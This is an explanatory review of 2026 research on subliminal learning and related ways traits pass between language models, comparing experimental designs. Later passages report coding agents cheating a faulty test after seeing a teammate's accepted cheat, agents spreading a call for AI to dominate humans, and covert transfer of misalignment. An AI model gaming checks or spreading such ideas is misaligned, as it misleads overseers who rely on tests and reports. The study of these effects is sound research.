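# Experimental designs that isolate how traits pass from one AI model to another

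## Background: how a model can pick up a trait from another model's output

A language model can acquire a trait from another model by reading that model's output or by training on it. A trait is any measurable tendency, such as naming owls as a favourite animal or giving harsh answers. Researchers use "teacher" for the model that has the trait and produces the output, and "student" for the model that may acquire the trait. The carrier is the material that passes between them, such as number lists, code, paraphrases or messages. The student sometimes acquires the trait even though the carrier never mentions it and human readers see no connection between the two.

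Alex Cloud and colleagues reported the best-known case in 2025 and named it subliminal learning; *Nature* published their study in 2026. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría, 2026) lists two kinds of trait from that study, animal preferences and misalignment (a tendency towards harmful behaviour), and three carriers: number sequences, code and written-out reasoning. Cloud and colleagues also offered a theoretical explanation, summarised in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026): under suitable conditions, training on a teacher's outputs moves a student that began with the same weights in a direction aligned with the teacher. The original study found no transfer between models with independent starting weights.

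Models now do much of the work of training other models. They write synthetic training data, filter text collections, label preferences and judge outputs, as Feng, Springer and colleagues point out in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026). The practical worry is that a trait could pass to the student model through this material and go undetected if tests measure only how well the student does its task.

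### Tokens, weights and fine-tuning

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which can be words, parts of words, digits, or punctuation. At each position it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A program draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again. The text available to the model at each step is its context. A chat model's context usually begins with a system prompt, a standing instruction that comes before the user's first message.

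Experimenters read a preference off these probabilities, or off how often a word turns up in sampled answers. Percentages close to 0 or 100 are awkward to compare, so some studies report log-odds instead. An answer with probability $p$ has log-odds $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. For a choice between two answers $y^+$ and $y^-$ to a prompt $s$, Boix-Adsera and Tessler (2026), in *Model Hypnosis*, use

$$\ell(s)=\log\frac{P(y^+\mid s)}{P(y^-\mid s)}.$$

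Subtracting one log-odds from another gives a log-odds ratio. In the replication by van der Weijden and colleagues, one student mentions Donald Trump in about 78% of its answers, compared with 0.06% for a comparison student, which is a log-odds ratio of about 8.6. A rise from 9.5% to 39% would give about 1.8. When an answer is rare, a small change in percentage points can produce a large log-odds ratio, so it helps to look at the percentages too.

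A model's weights are the numbers that training sets and that stay fixed while the model answers. Its activations are the numbers it computes for each text. Researchers often analyze the residual stream, a vector for each token that every layer reads from and adds to. A steering vector is a fixed vector that can push the model's answers towards a trait when added to the residual stream.

Fine-tuning means further training on a comparatively small set of examples. For pairs of a prompt $x$ and a reply $z$ from a dataset $\mathcal{D}$, Morgulis and Hewitt (2026), in *Subliminal Steering*, write the quantity to minimise as

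$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=-\mathbb{E}_{(x,z)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\log p_{\theta}(z\mid x)\right],$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights under training. In words: make the example replies more probable. If the replies are number lists, nothing in this formula rewards any opinion about animals, which is why the result below surprised people.

Most of these experiments leave the original weights alone and use LoRA (low-rank adaptation). LoRA freezes each weight matrix $W_0$ and trains a small addition to it:

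$$W=W_0+\frac{\alpha}{r}BA.$$

If $W_0$ has $d$ rows and $k$ columns, then $B$ is $d\times r$ and $A$ is $r\times k$. The rank $r$ is much smaller than $d$ or $k$, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the change. For a 4,000 by 4,000 matrix, a rank of 8 leaves 64,000 numbers to train instead of 16 million.

### The cat experiment

The standard experiment starts from a single base model, often Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a chat model from Alibaba whose weights anyone can download. Experimenters turn this model into the teacher by giving it a system prompt, without changing its weights. The prompt begins "You love cats. You think about cats all the time." The rest is an instruction to let that love influence the model's answers.

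The teacher then continues number lists. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026) gives an example in which the user supplies 796, 689 and 494 and asks for no more than ten further numbers of up to three digits, and nothing else. The teacher replies with 873, 762, 654, 546, 435, 324, 213, 102. These numbers follow a clear pattern, each about 110 lower than the last, but the reply doesn't mention cats.

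A filter then discards any reply that contains anything except numbers in the requested format. A stricter version in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) adds an AI judge told to flag numbers that could hint at cats. The judge's instructions include examples such as 9 for a cat's nine lives, 18 for the hours a cat sleeps, and the sequence 99 97 116, which spells "cat" in character codes.

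The student is a fresh copy of the same base model. Experimenters fine-tune it on the surviving pairs of prompt and reply, without the cat prompt, so its training examples contain only requests for numbers and the numbers given in reply. They then ask it for its favourite animal in many wordings and count how often it names the cat.

Experiment sizes have become fairly standard across the 2026 studies. Blank and colleagues; Hu and colleagues; Morgulis and Hewitt; van der Weijden and colleagues; and Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, all train on 10,000 examples, and all use LoRA at rank 8 for at least their main comparison with the original study. The number of passes the student makes through the data varies more, from two to ten. The usual test has 50 questions. Nief's group and van der Weijden's each sample 100 answers per question, or 5,000 in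 all.

With this recipe, Nief and colleagues found that Qwen named the cat in 39.0% of its answers, up from 9.5% before fine-tuning. Some students answer with more than one word, such as "Purrfect! Cats, of course!"

The effect does not appear in every model. Ministral-8B showed almost none of it in tests by van der Weijden and colleagues, and Morgulis and Hewitt found meaningful transfer from a prompted teacher in only one of four models. The effect also depends on LoRA rank, enough that the research groups disagree about whether it is entirely a by-product of LoRA.

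### Two baselines

A figure of 39% means little without a baseline. One obvious baseline is the base model before any fine-tuning, such as Nief's 9.5%. It shows how much the student changed, but it doesn't separate the effect of training on number lists from the effect of those lists coming from a teacher with a cat prompt. Training on thousands of number lists might alter a chat model's answers about animals regardless of their source.

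So careful studies add a control student, trained from the same base model with the same settings and amount of data, but on number lists from a neutral teacher. Morgulis and Hewitt count a preference as transferred only if its probability in the student is higher than in both the base model and the control student.

A control student is useful when comparison with the untrained model alone would mislead. Tang and colleagues found that long training on number lists made their students worse at ordinary language modelling. Their control students got worse by a similar amount without acquiring a preference, so the damage came from the training rather than the trait. Van der Weijden and colleagues found that Qwen students of animal-loving teachers gave a valid one-animal answer only about half the time, while the untrained model and the control students both did so about 99% of the time, so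 that disturbance came with the teacher's trait. The comparison with control students also showed that some preferences failed to pass on. Students of teachers that loved elephants, dogs or tigers named their teacher's animal less often than the control students did.

Studies use different neutral teachers, and the choice affects what a comparison can isolate. Van der Weijden and colleagues use a model with no special prompt, while Blank and colleagues use a neutral system prompt. In both cases, the two teachers differ in more than the reference to cats, because one also received several sentences of emotional instruction. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) describes a closer match. One teacher is told "Keep the months January and September in mind while answering", and its control is told "Keep two months in mind while answering". This makes it much easier to attribute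 a difference between their students to the particular months.

### What a rise in the trait establishes

A causal effect is a contrast between two conditions: the outcome under one, minus the outcome under the other, with everything else the same. For the cat experiment,

$$\text{effect}=\bar{Y}_{\text{cat teacher}}-\bar{Y}_{\text{neutral teacher}},$$

where $\bar{Y}$ is the average rate at which students name the cat. In medicine nobody can give the same patient both the drug and the placebo and compare the two outcomes from an identical starting point. A model's weights, by contrast, are a file, and both students can start from exact copies of it. Chance still enters through the sampling of the number lists and through the training itself, hence the average over several runs.

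If the effect is clearly above zero, something passed from teacher to student. The student received only the number lists, not the cat prompt, so the lists must have carried it.

This result doesn't show how the lists passed on the preference for cats. A few hints about cats may have slipped past the filter. Amir Zur and colleagues have proposed that raising the probability of "owl" inside a model may also raise the probability of certain unrelated number tokens, and vice versa. Simon Schrodi and colleagues point to divergence tokens, the places in a list where teachers with different traits would choose different next tokens. Blank and colleagues argue that the teacher's prompt acts like a steering vector and that fine-tuning installs a similar vector in the student. All of these explanations predict that the student will name cats more often, so measuring that increase more precisely, or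 in more models, will not distinguish between them.

Inspecting the lists does not settle the question either, because whether a trace of the trait is found can depend on the method used to look for it. Van der Weijden and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell a panda-loving teacher's lists from neutral ones, and it scored 0.53, where guessing gives 0.50. Hu and colleagues used the unchanged base model instead, searching for the system prompt that would make a given set of lists most probable under that model. In 18 of 20 runs on Qwen data, the search returned a prompt naming the right animal.

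The same search also worked on lists that had failed to change a student, including lists from Llama models, which barely respond to the standard recipe. So if a student's cat count doesn't change, the training data may have held no signal, or this student, with these settings, may not have picked it up.

### Why the mechanism matters in practice

Three obvious ways to stop a trait from spreading act on different mechanisms. Filtering the carrier text for words related to the trait removes the words that cause semantic priming, in which related concepts make an answer more likely whatever the text says about them. Choosing a teacher built from a different base model than the student's weakens subliminal learning, in which training on apparently unrelated data changes the student's weights. Clearing the context before the next question removes in-context inference, in which the student draws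 a conclusion from text in its context without any change to its weights.

Filtering out animal words can do very little to stop a trait from passing through lists of numbers, which contain no such words. Tang and colleagues replaced a teacher's lists with synthetic ones that kept only the frequencies of its first numbers, drawing every number independently of the rest. These lists still produced 40–92% of the original transfer in Pythia-160M, a small open model, but only 5–36% in the larger OLMo-1B.

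In the same study, changing the base model reduced transfer much more, but didn't always prevent it. When Pythia teachers and students came from the same model, 97% of students ended up with a stronger preference than every control student. When the models differed in both starting weights and the order of their pretraining data, 19% of students still did, mostly by very small margins.

Changing the model is a much weaker defence against influence through the prompt. Boix-Adsera and Tessler leave the weights unchanged and combine many slight choices of wording in a prompt until the model's answer flips. Prompts that work on one model often push other models the same way. Deleting the text would remove the influence, because the model itself has not changed.

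Clearing the context can suppress a fine-tuned student's trait even though the trait is in its weights. The student that named the cat in 39.0% of its answers was both trained and questioned under Qwen's default system prompt. When Nief and colleagues questioned such students with an empty system prompt, the figure was 2.6%. An experimenter who saw only that drop might wrongly conclude that the preference had been in the context.

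## Three mechanisms and how to tell them apart

To determine whether a trait is in the context or in the weights, researchers need a definition of each mechanism that specifies which interventions would eliminate its effect and which would not.

### Definitions by intervention

$Y(\theta,x)$ is the rate at which a model with weights $\theta$ shows the trait when its context contains the text $x$ and the test question. The base model's weights are $\theta_0$, and $x=\varnothing$ means that the context contains no carrier text.

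In-context inference is a change of behaviour that comes from a conclusion the model draws from text in its context. It contributes to the difference

$$Y(\theta_0,x)-Y(\theta_0,\varnothing),$$

which has the same weights in both terms. Deleting the text abolishes the effect. So does editing the text until it no longer supports the conclusion, even if nearly all the words stay the same.

*Belief Dynamics* gives this idea a mathematical form. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) treats learning from context as Bayesian inference over hidden concepts that the model acquired in pretraining. For a hidden concept $k$, a text $x$ and an answer $y$, the standard equations are

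$$p(y\mid x)=\sum_k p(y\mid k,x)\,p(k\mid x),\qquad p(k\mid x)\propto p(x\mid k)\,p(k).$$

Suppose $k$ is "this speaker likes owls". The text "I love owls" is much more probable if $k$ is true, so it raises the probability of $k$, while "I hate owls" lowers it. A model that infers $k$ from text should therefore react in opposite ways to the two sentences.

Semantic priming should shift the model's output in the same direction in both cases, because the word "owl" is present in both. *Exploring BERT's Sensitivity to Lexical Cues using Tests from Semantic Priming* (2020) studies BERT, an early language model that fills in missing words. It defines priming as an increase in the probability BERT gives a word when a related word is present instead of an unrelated one. In the paper's example, BERT completes "I want to become a ___" after either "airplane" or "table". If "pilot" is more probable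 after "airplane", then "airplane" has primed it. Priming disappears if the related word is replaced with an unrelated one, but not if the text says something different about the related word.

For weight-level subliminal learning, the relevant difference is between the student of a teacher with the trait and a control student, with no carrier text in either context:

$$Y(\theta_{\text{trait}},\varnothing)-Y(\theta_{\text{neutral}},\varnothing).$$

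Restoring the base model's weights removes the effect, and with LoRA this only requires switching off the small addition to each matrix. But it would also erase anything else the student learned during fine-tuning, including plain facts. The more specific test is to have a neutral model write training data with the same content.

Gisler, He and Qiu (2026), in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, ran this test on GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model. A dolphin-loving teacher and a neutral copy paraphrased the same 1,000 sentences on subjects unrelated to animals, and an AI judge discarded unfaithful paraphrases. Students of the dolphin-loving teacher named dolphins 19.1 percentage points more often than students of the neutral copy. The difference came from the teacher's wording, because both sets of paraphrases had the same meaning, apart from any slight shifts that the judge missed.

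### Location, meaning and stance

These mechanisms differ along more than one variable. Inference and subliminal learning differ in where the change lies. Priming differs from inference in how it responds to what the text says, and it can occur in either location.

A trait can also move from context into weights. One method that *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (2026) lists is context distillation, which trains a model to reproduce the outputs it gave with a prompt, so that it later behaves the same way without the prompt. The cat experiment works in almost the same way, except that the student sees only number lists. The preference starts in the teacher's context and ends up in the student's weights. Whether a trait is in context or in weights therefore depends on which model is examined and when.

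It is harder to determine whether a signal is related in meaning to the trait, because the answer can depend on the observer. Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, classify shifts in the teacher's output by their cause. A shift is semantic if it comes from relationships the model learned from its training data. For instance, a cat-loving model might write more nines because people say cats have nine lives. A shift is non-semantic if it comes from accidental connections inside the model, such as those left over from its random starting weights.

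To find out which kind carries the trait, they added random noise to the weight matrices:

$$W\leftarrow W+\sigma\,\mathrm{std}(W)\,\varepsilon.$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is a matrix of independent draws from a standard normal distribution, and $\sigma$ was 0.10 for Gemma 2B and 0.15 for Llama 3.1 8B. The same noisy copy served as both teacher and student. If learned associations carried the trait, the noise should have weakened the transfer. Instead, the change in preference grew by a factor of 1.9 in Gemma and 1.3 in Llama, so accidental structure can carry a trait. The result is weaker evidence about ordinary models, because the noise gave these models extra accidental structure.

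Blank and colleagues use steering vectors to explain how a meaningless shift in number choices can give a student a meaningful preference. Adding a vector for cats to a model makes it more likely to talk about cats and also changes its number choices in ways peculiar to that model. A student that learns the vector from these number choices also acquires the preference for cats. The same numbers do not lead another model to a vector for cats, because its quirks are different.

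Stance matters only if the text expresses one. A list of numbers cannot praise or disparage cats, so it has nothing to reverse. That leaves six combinations:

| Where the change lies | Related in meaning to the trait? | Reverses with the stance? | Mechanism | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context | Yes | Yes | In-context inference | Messages in praise of owls lead a model to favour owls |
| Context | Yes | No | Semantic priming | "Airplane" makes "pilot" more probable |
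| Context | No | No stance to reverse | Non-semantic prompting | A number in the prompt makes "owl" more probable |
| Weights | Yes | Yes | Learning from content, including out-of-context reasoning | Distances to an unnamed city teach a model that the city is Paris |
| Weights | Yes | No | Semantic priming during training | A text linking vermilion with joy leads a model to call water vermilion |
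| Weights | No | No stance to reverse | Weight-level subliminal learning | Number lists from a cat-loving teacher lead a student to favour cats |

Researchers have studied priming both in a model's context and in its weights. *Integrating Linguistic Theory and Neural Language Models* (2022) describes experiments that put a related word before a test sentence, and others that fine-tuned a model on sentences with one grammatical structure and tested whether this raised the probability it assigned to new sentences with that structure.

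The vermilion example comes from Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025), in *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*. They inserted one odd text at a time into a model's ordinary training, for 1,320 texts in all. For a keyword $w$ such as "vermilion" and a set of test openings $T_j$ such as "The color of the sand typically is", they measured

$$S_{\text{prime}}=\mathbb{E}_j\left[\frac{P_{\text{after}}(w\mid T_j)}{P_{\text{before}}(w\mid T_j)}\right].$$

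A score of 1 means no average change. After training on a text that linked vermilion with joy, the model also gave vermilion as the colour of sand, polluted water and human skin. The text gave no reason for any of these answers, so they look like priming rather than inference. Priming was strong mainly when the keyword was surprising, meaning that its probability in the original text was below about one in a thousand. This link was much weaker when Sun and colleagues put the same texts in the context instead of training on them. Priming from training and priming from context fit the same definition, but they may work differently inside the model.

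Priming during training is an obvious alternative explanation whenever the training text mentions the trait. Gisler and colleagues tested for it by training students on a neutral model's paraphrases of insults to dolphins. These students named the dolphin in 34.4% of answers, compared with 31.8% for the untrained model, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The researchers take this result to rule out priming by frequent mention.

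### What each mechanism predicts

The table below applies the definitions to five interventions. It describes pure cases, and a real experiment can mix them.

| Intervention | In-context inference | Semantic priming | Weight-level subliminal learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear the context before the test | Effect disappears | Disappears if the related word was in the context, stays if it came through training | Effect stays |
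| Use a teacher with another base model | Stays if the new text makes the same claims | Stays if the new text has the same related words | Weakens or disappears |
| Have a neutral model paraphrase the text | Stays | Stays as long as related words survive | Weakens or disappears |
| Invert the stance in the text | Reverses | Stays | Stays, if the text has a stance at all |
| Mention the trait word without a stance | Little change | Effect appears | No effect from the mention alone |

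The result in the paraphrase row depends on which model does the paraphrasing. A teacher with the trait can add the signal when it rewords a text, as the dolphin experiment showed, while a neutral model should remove it. Accounts of the direct evidence differ. Hadley and Gultepe write that paraphrasing destroyed the signal in Schrodi and colleagues' experiments, while Gisler and colleagues describe reduced transfer after the student's task prompts were reworded. Paraphrasing can also disturb a test of inference, because Boix-Adsera and Tessler steered models using only choices between paraphrases. Averaging over many paraphrases makes the result less likely to depend on one lucky wording.

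Inverting the stance in the training text is also different from inverting it in the teacher's prompt. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) trained students on scores from a judge model with a favourite animal. They found that a judge told to hate the animal had largely the same number preferences as one told to love it. We therefore can't predict in general what a student will learn from a teacher that hates owls, because the outcome depends on how the prompt changes the teacher's output.

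A neutral mention of an animal does not fully separate priming from inference. People who bring up owls probably like them more than average, so a model that reasons well might slightly raise its estimate of how much the speaker likes owls. An experimenter could remove the reason for that inference, while keeping the word, by saying that the animal was chosen at random. Training on neutral mentions would also help interpret the test that used insults to dolphins, where a rise from repeating the word could have cancelled out a fall from the insults.

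### Three hard cases

Zur, Loftus and colleagues found in *It's Owl in the Numbers* that telling Qwen it loves the number 087 makes it more likely to name the owl as its favourite animal. The weights stay fixed, so this is not weight-level learning. The number is no evidence about owls and has no obvious connection with them, so the effect belongs in the third row of the table of combinations. Boix-Adsera and Tessler place their own results there too when they call them an in-context analogue of subliminal learning. If the model turned out to have learned to associate 087 with owls from its training text, the owl effect would count as priming.

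An idea stored entirely in text can survive a context reset. In Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues' *Mind Viruses* (2026), AI agents keep an idea after a reset because they wrote it into their memory files. The weights never changed, and deleting the files along with the context would remove the idea, although the table of predictions would seem to place it in the weights. A reset therefore has to clear everything that the system will later load back in, including files, notes and saved messages.

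The opposite error, mistaking a trait stored in the weights for in-context inference, is possible with the student models of Nief and colleagues. The models' preference for cats largely disappears without the system prompt used in training. But that prompt contains no information about cats, and restoring the original weights removes the preference even with the prompt in place, so the prompt only triggers the preference. To test for in-context inference, an experimenter should delete only the carrier text.

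### Out-of-context reasoning

Sometimes a model draws a conclusion from evidence it saw only in training. Evans (2026), in *Out-of-Context Reasoning in LLMs*, uses the term out-of-context reasoning for cases where a model reaches a conclusion that requires non-trivial reasoning that does not appear in its context. This reasoning may happen while the model computes its answer, or partly during training.

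The Paris example comes from Treutlein, Choi and colleagues' *Connecting the Dots* (2024). They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on about 5,000 documents for each of five unnamed cities. A typical document gave the distance from "City 50337" to a known city at least 2,000 kilometres away. No single document identified the city. Afterwards the model could often answer questions about which country City 50337 was in, or what people ate there, with none of the documents in its context.

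This works like inference, because different distances would have pointed to a different city. But clearing the context does not remove the conclusion, since it is stored in the weights. An experimenter who treated all inference as in-context and all weight change as subliminal learning could not classify this case.

The change inside the model can look much like the one proposed for subliminal learning. Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, trained LoRA additions to a single layer of Gemma 3 12B on several out-of-context reasoning tasks. In one, the model learned to choose consistently risky or consistently safe options and was then tested on whether it could describe itself correctly. The vectors that LoRA added at 20 positions in a training example and at 20 positions in an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar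 almost all lay along the same line. Training a single steering vector from scratch worked at least as well as LoRA on the tasks without a hidden trigger. On this account, much of the apparent reasoning happens because training finds a direction for a concept the model already had.

Hadley and Gultepe go further and classify subliminal learning as a form of out-of-context reasoning. They also found that the similarity has a limit. A steering vector trained on number lists from a prompted teacher did not reliably transfer the preference, although one trained on lists from a steered teacher did. Even where the internal change is the same, the data differ. A reader with a map can work out the city from the distances, but the number lists contain no such evidence about cats.

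If a model cannot identify a trait from training data placed in its context, that is only weak evidence that the data have no readable meaning. Hadley and Gultepe report that models failed to identify the trait when Cloud and colleagues put hundreds or thousands of examples in the context. But GPT-3.5, without written reasoning, also essentially failed to identify the cities from up to 200 documents in its context, even though those documents certainly contained the evidence.

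Training a different base model on the same data is a better check. GPT-4 also inferred the cities from distances, and did so better than GPT-3.5. But number lists from a teacher that prefers cats should pass little or none of that preference to a student with a different base model.

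## Tests with the weights held fixed

Keeping the weights fixed at $\theta_0$ rules out weight-level subliminal learning, so a difference between two sets of answers can come only from the text in the context or from chance in sampling. Without training, each run also takes less compute, so researchers can compare thousands of contexts instead of a handful of student models. They still need further controls to show which feature of the text mattered, and why.

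### Showing, clearing and replacing the carrier

One control is to put the teacher's data in the model's context instead of training on it. The experimenter supplies a few hundred number lists from a teacher that prefers cats, asks the model for its favourite animal, and repeats the test with lists from a neutral teacher. If the preference appears only after training, having the lists in context was not enough to transfer it.

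The closest evidence comes from a slightly different test, in which a model tries to name the trait. Hu and colleagues gave GPT-5.4-mini samples of the lists, along with scores for earlier guesses, and had it propose system prompts that would fit them. It never named the right animal in 20 runs. However, GPT-5.4-mini had not written the lists, and a model that can't name a trait might still shift its own preference after reading the lists. Asking the original model for its favourite animal would be more informative.

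A test can hold the weights fixed and still use training to put a preference into the context. Hu and colleagues' own method left Qwen's weights unchanged but used gradient descent, the procedure that normally adjusts weights, to train 128 input vectors that took the place of the system prompt. The training used the same lists and objective as fine-tuning. Qwen then generated text descriptions of the trained vectors. With these texts as system prompts, Qwen named the teacher's animal 88% of the time, compared with 5% under its default prompt.

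Clearing the context is a check in the other direction, since a model with fixed weights should then answer as it did before.

Models that exchange messages are harder to study, because the sender writes something different in each run and the receiver's reply affects what comes next. An experimenter can break this loop by replacing a message. In *Corrupting Ties*, Chataigner, Arzaghi and colleagues (2026) ran networks of Qwen and Gemma agents twice on the same cases, once undisturbed and once with some replies replaced by a prepared biased one. The agents made yes-or-no predictions, such as whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year.

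For each agent, let $D^+$ be the share of decisions that moved to the biased answer after the swap, and $D^-$ the share that moved away from it. Then

$$D=D^++D^-,\qquad BA=D^+-D^-,$$

where $D$ is the total share of changed decisions and $BA$ is bias adoption. An agent with $D^+=12\%$ and $D^-=10\%$ changed 22% of its decisions, but its bias adoption is only 2%. It was mostly unsettled, not persuaded. Chataigner and colleagues found models that adopted the bias, models that changed their answers without a consistent direction, models that moved away from the bias, and models that barely reacted. A study that counted only changed answers would have treated the first three alike.

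Replacing a message changed decisions most in chains and cycles and less in densely connected networks. In a star-shaped network, the central agent had more influence than the others.

### Many weak cues in one prompt

Boix-Adsera and Tessler used fixed weights to measure effects too small to notice in any single prompt. Each prompt combined irrelevant material with a question that had two possible answers. The material was a list of animals, a block of request metadata, a short story with each sentence worded in one of several ways, or the same story with typos. The questions were whether the model prefers 5 or 7, whether it is right to cause one harm to prevent five greater ones, and whether the model is conscious. For every combination of material and question, twelve in all, they ran each of the 16 models on 12,000 random prompts.

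They then fitted a formula that predicts the log-odds of one answer against the other:

$$\hat{\ell}(s)=\beta_0+\sum_{i=1}^{L}\beta_i(s_i).$$

Here $s_i$ is the fragment in slot $i$ of the prompt (such as the third animal in the list), $\beta_i(s_i)$ is its estimated contribution, and $\beta_0$ is a constant. The formula has no terms for combinations of fragments, but on prompts left out of the fitting it explained a median of about 75% of the variation in log-odds, and between 54% and 93% in nine out of ten model-setting pairs.

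The cues' contributions roughly add up, so many slight cues in the same direction can have a large effect. The gap in log-odds between the most extreme prompts was on average about ten times the standard deviation among random prompts. In one case, changing only the paraphrases in the story raised the probability that Qwen3-8B would answer "yes" to the harm question from 6% to 99.93%. Models that reason before answering were also susceptible. GPT-5.6-terra answered "yes" to the same question 31% of the time with one set of typos in the story and 87% of the time with another.

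It would be easy to take the additive pattern as a sign of something cruder than inference. But Bayesian inference can produce the same pattern. If the fragments are independent of one another given the answer, Bayes' rule gives

$$\log\frac{P(y^+\mid s)}{P(y^-\mid s)}=\log\frac{P(y^+)}{P(y^-)}+\sum_{i=1}^{L}\log\frac{P(s_i\mid y^+)}{P(s_i\mid y^-)},$$

so each piece of evidence adds its own amount to the log-odds. The argument against inference has to come from the content of the cues. A typo in a story about a walk is no reason to prefer 5 to 7.

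It is harder to say whether the cues work by priming or by accidental links inside one model. Prompts transferred between models most reliably within a model family, and transfer was clearly above chance for animal lists and some of the paraphrase and metadata settings. Associations learned from similar training text should carry over like this, unlike accidents peculiar to one model. The result for one pair of lists looks a lot like priming. Qwen2.5-32B approved of causing the one harm after a list that included wasps, rats, vipers and vultures, and rejected it after one with penguins, red pandas and snow leopards. Boix-Adsera and Tessler suggest that shared associations may explain the transfer but have not tested this.

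### Numbers that raise an animal's probability

Zur and colleagues told Qwen2.5-7B that it loved the number 23, and this single cue raised the probability that it would name the cat as its favourite animal from 1% to 90%.

One proposed explanation for such effects is token entanglement. A model's vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens, but the vector from which it computes their probabilities has only thousands of dimensions, so it can't adjust every token's probability independently. If "owl" and "087" are entangled, a teacher model that favors owls will write "087" slightly more often. A student trained on the teacher's lists of numbers will learn to give "087" a higher probability, which will also raise the probability of "owl".

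Several findings fit this account. For most animals, the entangled numbers were more common in lists from that animal's teacher than in lists from other teachers. Prompting and training also tended to work for the same animals, such as bears, cats and penguins, and to fail for the same ones, such as bulls, dogs and lions. Prompting worked for 12 of 18 animals and training for 7. When Zur and colleagues stopped a GPT-4.1 nano teacher from sampling low-probability tokens, the transfer rate for owls fell from 60% to about 28%, so those tokens seem to explain only part of the transfer.

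These results don't show that the link behind the prompt effect also drives training. The prompt places 23 in the model's input, together with an instruction to love it, and the model processes both through all its layers before answering. Fine-tuning instead changes the weights so that certain numbers become more probable as outputs. The entanglement account of training depends on a link between two output probabilities, and the prompt doesn't isolate that link. The overlap in successful animals could also arise because some animals are easy to promote by almost any method.

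Chauhan and Shah (2026), in *Covert Trait Propagation Is Representation Alignment*, found that similar output vectors are not enough even for the prompt effect. They compared two versions of Llama-3.2-1B, one with instruction tuning (further training to follow requests) and one without. Number prompts raised the probability of 18 out of 20 animals in the tuned version but only 1 in the untuned version, although the two versions had nearly identical vectors for output tokens. Perhaps the untuned model doesn't act on the "you love" in the prompt. Chauhan and Shah propose a neutral prompt, "the number is n", as the decisive next test, which would help show whether the number is enough or the model must also be told to like it.

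*Subliminal Prompting Beyond Static Geometry* (Velmurugan, 2026) gives the entanglement account only limited support. Velmurugan measured how much each of 1,110 numbers raised the probability of each of 18 animals in Llama 3.1, and how much each animal raised the probability of each number. The average correlation between the two effects was 0.11 in the 8B model and 0.08 in the 70B model. The similarity of the output vectors predicted the effect of a number prompt less well in the larger model.

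Velmurugan then checked three measures taken from fixed models against published results for trained students. None met the preset standard for predicting which of 16 animals would transfer. Vector similarity came closest, with a correlation of 0.56. That is not negligible, and a check with 16 animals and one training run each could easily miss a real relationship. Schrodi and colleagues challenge the account more directly in their work on divergence tokens, where they argue that training can transfer a trait without entanglement.

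### Ideas that pass from agent to agent

A number prompt given to one model can also affect other models. In *Thought Virus*, Weckbecker, Müller and colleagues (2026) arranged six Qwen2.5-7B agents in a chain, with each agent writing a message to the next. They used a system prompt to instruct the first agent to favour a number linked to a target animal. After running 20 conversations per number, they gave each agent the messages it had sent or received and sampled 200 answers about its favourite animal, excluding the few runs in which a message named the target.

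They also ran control conversations about randomly chosen numbers. These also made agents more likely to name the lion, so a comparison with untouched agents would have exaggerated the effect. Relative to these controls, the lion-linked numbers on average made the first agent name the lion about 20 times as often and the sixth agent about twice as often. Of ten animals, only three still showed a significant difference by the end of the chain.

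The carrier here is less hidden than the title suggests, because the messages usually mention the number. Each agent along the chain therefore has much the same cue in its context as the first. The agents are also copies of one model, so they share its association between that number and lions. They may be passing on an open enthusiasm for the number, with each agent making the step to lions separately. Replacing only the number in a message would test this.

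The same study found small effects on truthfulness. After conversations about numbers chosen to raise accuracy on a test of common misconceptions, the first agent in a chain of three averaged 71.8% and the third averaged 74.2%. With numbers chosen to lower accuracy, they averaged 70.8% and 73.8%. An agent with a neutral prompt and no conversation scored 78.7%, so having a conversation at all lowered accuracy more than the choice of number changed it.

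Papadopoulos and colleagues studied open persuasion. In one experiment, six agents shared a coding project, and one tried to persuade the others of an idea by direct message. An AI judge scored each agent's memory file from 0 to 3 for advocacy of the idea, and only a 3 counted as adoption. A call for AI systems to dominate humans spread among agents running on DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 32B and Gemini 3 Flash, but not among those running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.4. Harmless ideas, such as whale conservation, generally spread better.

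A brief warning in the system prompt about such ideas made agents almost immune to them. Priming alone can't easily explain this, because the related words still reach the agent. But a warning is also an instruction, so the result doesn't show whether the unwarned agents had weighed the arguments and found them convincing or had just joined in.

### Cheating in teams of coding agents

The most detailed experiments with fixed weights concern reward hacking, or cheating on a task to pass an automated check. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test that every correct solution would fail. Its instructions were to avoid tricks to get past the tests and to report a task it could not complete. Many agents could open a record of their teammates' submissions,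 which usually labelled each one "accepted" or "rejected".

Every agent was a fresh session of an unchanged model, so Vaid could decide what each one saw. Most experiments used 14 problems, each run six times per condition (84 agents), and compared conditions within the same problem. In nearly all the experiments, AI readers blind to the condition checked the suspected cheats.

When the record contained one accepted cheat instead of none, cheating rose from 44% to 96% in gpt-5.6-luna, from 9% to 86% in gpt-4.1 and from 17% to 58% in gpt-5.6-terra. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where the record contained an accepted cheat.

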